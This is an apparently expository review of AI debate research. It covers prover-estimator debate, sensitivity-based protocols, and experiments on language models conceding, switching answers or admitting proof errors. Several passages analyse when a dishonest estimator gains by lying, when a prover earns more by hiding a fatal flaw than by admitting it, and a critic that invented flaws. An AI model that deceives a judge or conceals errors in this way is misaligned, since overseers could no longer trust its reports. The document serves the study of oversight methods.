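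*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the rule, which multiplies the stake by the size of the error. If the estimate is 0.9, a prover who calls it too low earns 0.1 of the stake if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. When the claim has a 90% chance of being true, the prover's expected gain from disputing the estimate is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The exact rule also changes when the prover should decline. Suppose the estimate is 70 per cent and the prover thinks it should be 75 per cent. Calling it too low earns 0.05 of the stake on average, and calling it too high loses 0.05. One direction always earns at least 0 on average, so a prover that can predict the outcome never does better by declining than by making the best dispute.

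An honest prover often can't predict how disputing an estimate will turn out, because in most rounds the outcome depends on what the estimator says next. If the estimator gives 98 per cent to a true claim and the prover calls this too low, the estimator can give the next subclaims very low probabilities, and the prover loses most of the stake. Declining to dispute the estimate guarantees a score of 0 for the round.

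The exact rules also include a small reward at the start. The prover answers the original question, and the estimator gives its probability that the answer is yes. A random draw then gives yes with that probability, and the prover gets the reward if the draw matches its answer. When both players are honest, the prover gets this reward and calls every later estimate correct. The estimator loses what the prover gains, so agreeing with a true answer slightly lowers its score.

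### Why honesty should pay

The theory's first result, completeness, is that an honest prover can win whatever the estimator does. Under the simplified scores with r = 3, suppose the estimator gives a true claim a 10 per cent chance. The prover calls this too low, but the estimator keeps its next probabilities consistent with that estimate, so the prover loses 3. The same happens in the second round, and the prover loses 9. In the last round, the judge finds the remaining subclaim true, so the prover gains 27 and finishes on 15. If the estimator had switched to honest probabilities in the second round, the prover would have gained 9 there, disputed nothing afterwards and finished on 6. The prover finishes ahead in both cases because r is greater than 2, which makes each stake larger than all the earlier ones combined.

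The second result, soundness, covers a prover that lies. The estimator only needs to give probabilities whose errors the prover can't predict, like the 90 per cent in the prime-number debate, and can do this without finding the flaw. The proof constructs these probabilities by starting with every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever the prover's choices would reveal a pattern in the errors, the procedure adjusts the probabilities to remove it. The number of adjustments needed is limited, so an estimator that incorporates them all needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. A lying prover then does about as well as if it had chosen the direction by tossing a coin.

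Nobody could run this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but training has to find one. The bound on the estimator's size also grows at least eightfold with each extra subclaim, so the prover can use only a few subclaims per round.

Soundness also assumes that the prover settles on a strategy and the estimator then responds to it. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium. In training, the estimator would have to keep up with every change in the prover.

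A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same knowledge and methods, as two copies of a model might. He accepted that a stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

### Arguments that depend on every step

Completeness also requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong.

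Suppose two thirds of studies support a drug, and a prover correctly claims that most do. To deny this consistently, an estimator must say that at least a random quarter of the supporting studies are wrong, which is enough to remove the majority. That means giving each supporting study a 75 per cent chance of being sound. An error of 25 percentage points on each supporting study therefore reverses the conclusion, so ρ is 4.

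Suppose a prover correctly tells the town clerk that none of the contract's ninety pages contains another way out. The estimator can say that exactly one page does, and that each page is equally likely to be the one. It then gives each page a 98.9 per cent probability of containing no other way out, which is only 1.1 points too low, but the overall conclusion is reversed. In this example, ρ is 90.

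This difference determines whether the estimator benefits from lying. Suppose the initial reward is 1 and the stakes in the next two rounds are 4 and 16. An honest estimator loses 1 in either debate. If it instead assigns the claim about the drug a probability of zero and keeps its next estimates consistent with that, it loses nothing until the last round, when the prover picks a supporting study and disputes the 75 per cent estimate as too low. The judge finds the study sound, so the estimator loses 16 × 0.25 = 4, more than it would have lost by being honest. In the contract debate, the same lie loses it only 16/90, or about 0.18, so the estimator does better by denying a true claim.

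If the stakes grew by a factor of 90 each round instead of 4, lying would again be heavily penalized. But the reward for a true answer would then be tiny compared with the largest stake, and training would need about as many debates to detect that reward as it would if the estimator guessed where to look.

An unstable argument therefore makes the method less useful but not unsafe, because the prover may fail to earn its reward for a true answer but still can't gain from a false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests using debate where many uncertain pieces of evidence support a conclusion, and leaving mathematical proofs, which need every step, to proof-checking software. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence. The judge would still need a reason to believe that the evidence is independent.

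The theory has changed since the post appeared. The original definition of stability contained an error that invalidated the main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and later became co-authors. The corrected version, from July 2026, also has the estimator give a joint probability distribution over all the subclaims in a round.

### Beth Barnes's reservations

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also thought the word "avoiding" in the title was a bit misleading. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, asked why, and whether she doubted that training could find the estimator in the proof. She answered that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. As she saw it, anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated,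 but the hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look the same.

Barnes wants a protocol that can recognise when the debaters would easily have found a flaw if there had been one, because an opponent's failure to object would then be good evidence that the argument is sound. Prover-estimator debate doesn't do this for unstable arguments. If the contract really has no other exit, the honest prover may be unable to earn its reward, even though it has read every page.

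She also found the stability requirement very strong, because it excluded any argument in which errors accumulate. The corrected definition allows some accumulation. An argument with three necessary steps has a ρ of 3, which is manageable, but the correction does not help the contract argument.

Barnes's other hope is that obfuscation is rare in practice, either because it's hard to construct for most questions or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. She thinks the honest debaters in her trials may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent evidence. Irving agreed and said that most experiments since then had been too small to detect the problem. To test how often stable arguments exist, Pfau proposed using questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the proof, which would be hidden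 from the judge. A dishonest debater could offer a different but valid proof, so an honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use.

### A test with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Hannah Guan and Charles Hou tried to train a prover and an estimator, each a separate copy of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover split the claim into subclaims, the estimator gave each one a probability, and the prover chose which subclaim to pursue. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, acted as the final judge and decided by majority vote over several checks.

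Guan and Hou ran up to 100 training iterations. In each one, they adjusted the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's answers. They updated the prover only every fifth iteration, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for finding bad estimates and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct answers.

Neither model improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and its probabilities did not move steadily closer to the judge's answers. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better, and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The largest run took four days for 120 iterations. In one transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the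 estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50 per cent even though it had the passage.

Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what gradient-based training can learn. Incoherent subclaims made the judge's answers noisy, which made the estimator harder to train and gave the prover a poor training signal. They call the failure structural and not just a matter of scale, but their evidence doesn't really establish this, since they also list small models and shallow debates among the likely causes. The smallest prover was updated only once every five iterations, or at most 20 times. An estimator that assigns 50 per cent to every subclaim should also be easy to exploit, because a prover that can identify the true subclaims gains half the stake every time. The prover didn't exploit it, which suggests that it couldn't tell which subclaims were true, or that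 training had barely changed it.

The experiment's rewards also differ from the theory's. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to be accurate rather than to minimise the prover's reward, so the two weren't playing a zero-sum game. They describe no option for the prover to call an estimate correct and score 0, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether provers would overuse or avoid that option. Overuse seems more likely for models this weak. If disputes lose points on average, a prover can raise its score by never disputing, which would leave the estimator's mistakes unchallenged. The experiment also didn't test obfuscation, because the models failed to learn even without deliberately hidden flaws.

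### A protocol with no way to agree

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the estimates. The first debater splits its claim into subclaims and answers yes or no to each. If the second debater shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim and the debate continues from there. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge checks the remaining subclaim, and the first debater wins if its answer was right.

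The same ρ measures sensitivity. If the first debater says that two thirds of the papers in a field support its claim, ρ is about 4 and the debate can go on. If it says that 50 of 99 papers do, a single mistake would remove the majority, and ρ is 50. If the limit were 10, the first debater would lose with this second argument even if all 50 papers were sound.

The second debater has no move for agreeing. If the claim is true and the first debater has a sufficiently stable argument for it, an honest first debater is certain to win. With rewards of 1 and −1, an honest second debater then gets −1, the same as it would get for resigning. Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both sides, but for a second debater facing a true claim, this means only that no other strategy would score better.

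In other formats, a debater that is bound to lose has a reason to lie. Here the second debater has almost no opportunity to invent a flaw, because it makes no arguments of its own and can only demonstrate sensitivity by a calculation or choose a subclaim. The lack of a reward for agreeing therefore wastes the judge's time but shouldn't mislead the judge.

If the claim is false, the second debater can look for the error without knowing where it is, by picking subclaims at random and favouring those that matter more to the conclusion. Each pick has at least a 1 in ρ chance of landing on another false answer, so over d rounds the debater catches the error with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64, and about 290 repetitions would catch the error 99 per cent of the time. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking the whole argument would mean examining 970,299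 of them.

These guarantees hold for each question, whereas those of prover-estimator debate hold only on average. The second debater's best strategy also doesn't depend on what the first one does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though they report no training runs. They prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if its only information about human judgment comes from answers to questions. Their protocol doesn't resolve Barnes's objection, since it also rejects true claims whose only arguments are too sensitive.

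Adding a reward for conceding could easily break this protocol. In a single run, a second debater facing a false claim may have only a 1 in 64 chance of winning, which gives it an expected score of about −0.97 if it argues on. It would concede for any higher score, and the judge would never look at the false claim. The developers could instead count about 290 repetitions as one debate, which the second debater wins if any of them exposes an error. A second debater that was sure the claim was false would have a 99 per cent chance of winning, and one that was sure it was true would have none. If conceding scored −0.5, it would be attractive only to a second debater that thought the claim had less than about a 25 per cent chance of being false, and each concession would save the judge 290 checks.

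## Experiments in which models give way to an opponent or admit an error

Language models often give way in an argument even when nobody rewards them for it. A judge can treat a concession as evidence that the opponent is right only if models concede more often when they are wrong than when they are right.

### Models that may adopt each other's answer

Jiang and colleagues provide the most direct test, since their protocol lets each model keep its answer or adopt its opponent's at every turn. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is harder than the other two. The researchers kept 620 questions on which one model in the pair was right and the other wrong. After up to five turns, a weaker model (GPT-4o-mini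 or Gemma-3-4B) gave the verdict.

Jiang and colleagues prompted each model to list the points of conflict, say which side had the stronger argument on each, and decide whether to change its answer. They did not train any models or give any rewards.

The new protocol produced more accurate verdicts than standard debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of benchmark, judge and pair of models. The average gain was 21.3 percentage points for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, but only 4.3 for GPT-4o and Claude. Standard debate was a weak baseline, since one of the two answers was always right and judges picked it only about half the time. Always taking the original answer of the more accurate model would have scored 64.6 per cent, slightly more than the new protocol's 62.1 per cent, although a developer would have to know which model was more accurate. With stronger judges, standard debate scored about 3 points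 higher than the new protocol, at least for GPT-4o and Claude.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had little influence on these results. The models ended up agreeing at least 96 per cent of the time, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Accuracy therefore depended on which model gave way. Jiang and colleagues report how often each model kept or abandoned right and wrong answers, and the rates below are calculated from their figures.

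| Model | Gave way when right (%) | Gave way when wrong (%) | Share of switches that led to the right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86 | 87 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 49 | 46 |
| GLM-4.6 | 59 | 69 | 66 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27 | 48 | 54 |

GPT-4o gave way almost every time, whether it was right or wrong. Most of its switches led to the right answer, but only because it had started out wrong more often than right. Kimi K2 was the best at giving way only when it was wrong, but it still abandoned a right answer about a quarter of the time.

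The harm is clearest for GPT-4o and Claude on HLE. Claude's original answer was right in 64 per cent of these disputes, but after the exchange the judges were right only about 38 per cent of the time. Since the judges nearly always accepted what the models agreed on, Claude must have given up many right answers. When the two models argued without seeing each other's reasoning, the same judges were right about 57 per cent of the time.

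The models' stated confidence would not have helped a judge decide which concessions to trust. Each model rated its confidence as low, medium or high, which Jiang and colleagues converted to 25, 50 and 75 per cent. They then measured the squared difference between this figure and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 on right answers and 0.54 on wrong ones. A model that always rated its confidence as high would score 0.06 and 0.56, so GLM-4.6 was probably just as confident when it switched to a wrong answer as when it switched to a right one. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are well calibrated when they keep or adopt a right answer and badly calibrated otherwise, but a model that was always highly confident would produce the same pattern.

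### Discussions without a judge

In multi-agent debate, several models discuss a question to improve their answers, then usually take a majority vote. There is no separate judge and no reward for winning. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites evidence that voting produces most of the reported gains and that discussion alone doesn't raise expected accuracy.

A model may change its answer just because it is asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect separately from the influence of other copies. Five copies of GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. When the copies disagreed, each answered again in three separate trials, once on its own, once after seeing the others' answers, and once after seeing their answers and reasoning. The copies changed 37 per cent of their answers when they answered again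 on their own.

Hao and colleagues then looked at the copies that had kept their answers when working alone. After seeing only the others' answers, copies that had been right switched to a wrong answer in 295 of 1,466 cases (20 per cent), while those that had been wrong and had at least one correct peer switched to the right answer in 349 of 920 cases (38 per cent). The two groups differed in how many peers backed their original answers. After adjusting for this, the rates were 24 and 33 per cent, so GPT-4o gave way only somewhat more readily when it was wrong.

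When the copies read the others' reasoning, the adjusted rates rose to 32 and 40 per cent. The arguments made the copies more willing to give way but no better at deciding when to do so.

These switches did not make the group's final answer more accurate overall. Compared with asking each copy again on its own, a full exchange of reasoning corrected 107 majority votes and made 107 others wrong. One reason is that nearly half of the copies that had held firmly to a wrong answer had no correct peer to follow. Hao and colleagues also tried telling the copies most likely to switch to think independently. This reduced both good and bad switches and did not detectably improve accuracy.

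The copies also followed the majority. When Hao and colleagues constructed the peers' answers themselves, the copies were right 14 per cent of the time with one correct peer in four, and 89 per cent with three in four. A two-sided debate has no majority to follow, so their test with a single peer, which always gave a wrong answer, is more relevant. All three models adopted the wrong answer more often when the peer gave a plausible but false argument than when it gave none. The rate rose from 64 to 87 per cent for GPT-4o, from 20 to 37 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 23 to 54 per cent for Qwen3-Plus. Hao and colleagues picked questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so its rates in ordinary discussion should be lower.

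Weaker models seem to gain even less from discussion. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, put GPT-4o-mini and two smaller models into groups of three and gave them questions on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. Models that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Group accuracy fell in 21 of 30 combinations of group and test, sometimes by less than one point. Wynn and colleagues didn't separate out the changes that would have happened without discussion, which may explain part of the difference from GPT-4o's results.

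*From Debate to Decision* (2026) warns that such groups may all agree on a wrong answer, the agreement trap that Jiang and colleagues describe.

### Why the habit may not survive training

Instructions do little to change how readily models give way. Wynn and colleagues told models that they would receive a point for each right answer and should maximise their points. The models abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. Jiang and colleagues told one model in a pair either to seek agreement or to resist it, and the number of correct verdicts changed by at most one in 126. Both experiments gave the models a goal only through instructions. Training that rewards winning could change their behaviour much more.

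Wynn and colleagues suggest that models may tend to agree because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains them to give responses that people rate highly. A model may learn to agree with what its users already believe, and then do the same with other models. Training for debate would come after this and reward something different.

Suppose a model starts win-or-lose training conceding 30 per cent of its debates and winning 40 per cent of those it argues to the end. If a win scores +1 and a loss or concession scores −1, arguing to the end averages −0.2. Training will therefore make concessions rarer, even if the model was wrong every time it conceded.

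A debater gains even more from arguing on when its opponent concedes readily. If the opponent concedes half of its debates and loses 40 per cent of the rest, a debater that never concedes wins 70 per cent. In self-play, both sides start with the same habit of conceding, so each gets a large reward for dropping it before the other does.

The Google DeepMind critic conceded often early in training and rarely by the end. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) gives more direct evidence that training can make a model less willing to accept corrections. Some models in the study were trained only on examples of resisting an argument. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, kept a right answer under pressure 55 per cent of the time, up from 27 per cent, but accepted right corrections only 19 per cent of the time, down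 from 59 per cent. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, acceptance fell from 61.5 to 13.7 per cent. These models weren't learning to win debates, but debate training that rewards only resistance could have a similar effect.

Nobody has reported training models with Jiang and colleagues' protocol, and they leave that training for later work. If developers rewarded a model whenever the judge accepted its original answer, it would learn never to adopt its opponent's. Rewarding both models for agreeing would keep them willing to adopt each other's answers, but they would get the same reward for agreeing on a wrong answer as on a right one.

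### Training models to accept the right corrections

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained models to give way at the right times, although not in a two-sided debate before a judge. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, discussed questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with known answers. At each turn, the speaker wrote several replies under different instructions, such as to accept the other's argument or to resist it. The discussion continued separately from each reply, for up to four turns or until the two models agreed.

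Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compared alternative replies to the same message and used direct preference optimisation to train models to favour the one with the higher score. A reply's score was the total points earned by the replies that followed from it, plus one point if its own answer matched the reference answer. They balanced the examples so that accepting a correction was the better reply about as often as resisting one.

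After this training, Llama-3.1-70B kept its correct answers 80 per cent of the time, up from 55, and accepted valid corrections 69 per cent of the time, up from 62. Before training, an empty challenge that asked the model whether it was sure reduced its accuracy on trivia questions from 73 to 40 per cent. Afterwards, it made almost no difference.

The training also helped when the model worked with a weaker partner. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B discussed common-sense questions that neither had seen in this training. When the larger model answered first, the training raised the pair's average accuracy after discussion from 73.2 to 78.5 per cent.

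The TriviaQA reference answers showed who was right, so the value of giving way depended on the truth, as in the reward that Elasky's team proposed for critics. The approach has the same limitation on questions to which nobody knows the answer. A model might still apply what it learned to such questions, depending on what exactly it learned.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict about 96 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's decisions to switch answers from the probabilities the model assigned to its current answer and to the alternative. Once they took these into account, whether the alternative was right made no significant difference. The model had learned to choose whichever answer it rated more plausible. This works well for trivia, where plausible answers are often right, but when the model's own knowledge is wrong, it would reject the correction.

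### Rewarding a prover for admitting that its proof is wrong

A model can admit an error without facing an opponent. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs and then grade its own work. Only one model argues for an answer, so this isn't a two-sided debate before a judge either. Without this training, a model that wrote and assessed a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier could easily find errors.

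The verifier is a model that grades proofs 1 if they are complete, 0.5 if they have minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they have a fatal flaw. Write s for the verifier's grade, s′ for the grade the prover gives itself, and m for the quality of the prover's written assessment, from 0 to 1. Provided that the response follows the required format, the prover's reward is

0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m.

If the written assessment gets full marks (m = 1), the rewards are as follows.

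| Verifier's grade | Prover claims 1 | Prover claims 0.5 | Prover claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (complete) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A prover with a fatally flawed proof gets a reward of 0.24 for admitting the flaw and nothing for claiming success. A correct proof earns much more, so the prover can't do well just by admitting that its proofs are bad. It does best by finding and fixing its errors before it answers.

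Admitting an error also does not lower the prover's grade for the proof, because the verifier grades the proof separately from the prover's assessment of it. But in a debate, the judge reads the admission and may give the opponent the win because of it.

Admitting an error increases the prover's expected reward only if the verifier is likely to notice it. Suppose the prover knows that its proof has a fatal flaw, which the verifier will find with probability v. If the verifier misses the flaw, it gives the proof full marks. Claiming success then earns 1 − v on average, while admitting the flaw earns 0.24v + 0.76(1 − v), which is higher only if v is above one half. If the verifier has only a 30 per cent chance of finding the flaw, hiding it earns 0.70 on average and admitting it earns about 0.60. Critics face a similar problem with flaws that are too subtle to explain to the judge.

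The trained model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It achieved these results with a very large search, starting from 64 proofs per problem and checking each one 64 times. On problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real errors in its proofs. In a separate test, the model produced 32 proofs for each problem, and those it graded highest were considerably better than average, which is good evidence that its self-assessments were informative. But Shao and colleagues don't compare the model with one trained without the reward for self-assessment, so it is unclear how much that reward contributed.

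Mathematicians graded a sample of proofs, and Shao and colleagues trained the verifier to match those grades. At first, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade, even if it complained about errors that weren't there. They fixed this by having experts rate the verifier's criticisms too, and training another model to do the same. This model's average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades remained just as accurate. Kenton and colleagues had no such check on their critic, which invented flaws.

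In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the mathematicians' grades. The verifier reviewed each new proof many times, and further checks confirmed or rejected the errors it reported. If enough of the reviews that gave the lowest grade were confirmed, the proof received that grade. If no reported error was confirmed, the proof counted as correct. Shao and colleagues found that these labels agreed well with expert judgment, but if every review missed a flaw, the label would have trained the verifier to accept it and the prover to claim success.

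Li and colleagues call this training "debate-like" because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. The rewards, however, differ from those in a debate. The verifier is rewarded for matching the correct grade and gains nothing when the prover fails, so it gets as much reward for accepting a correct proof as for exposing a wrong one.
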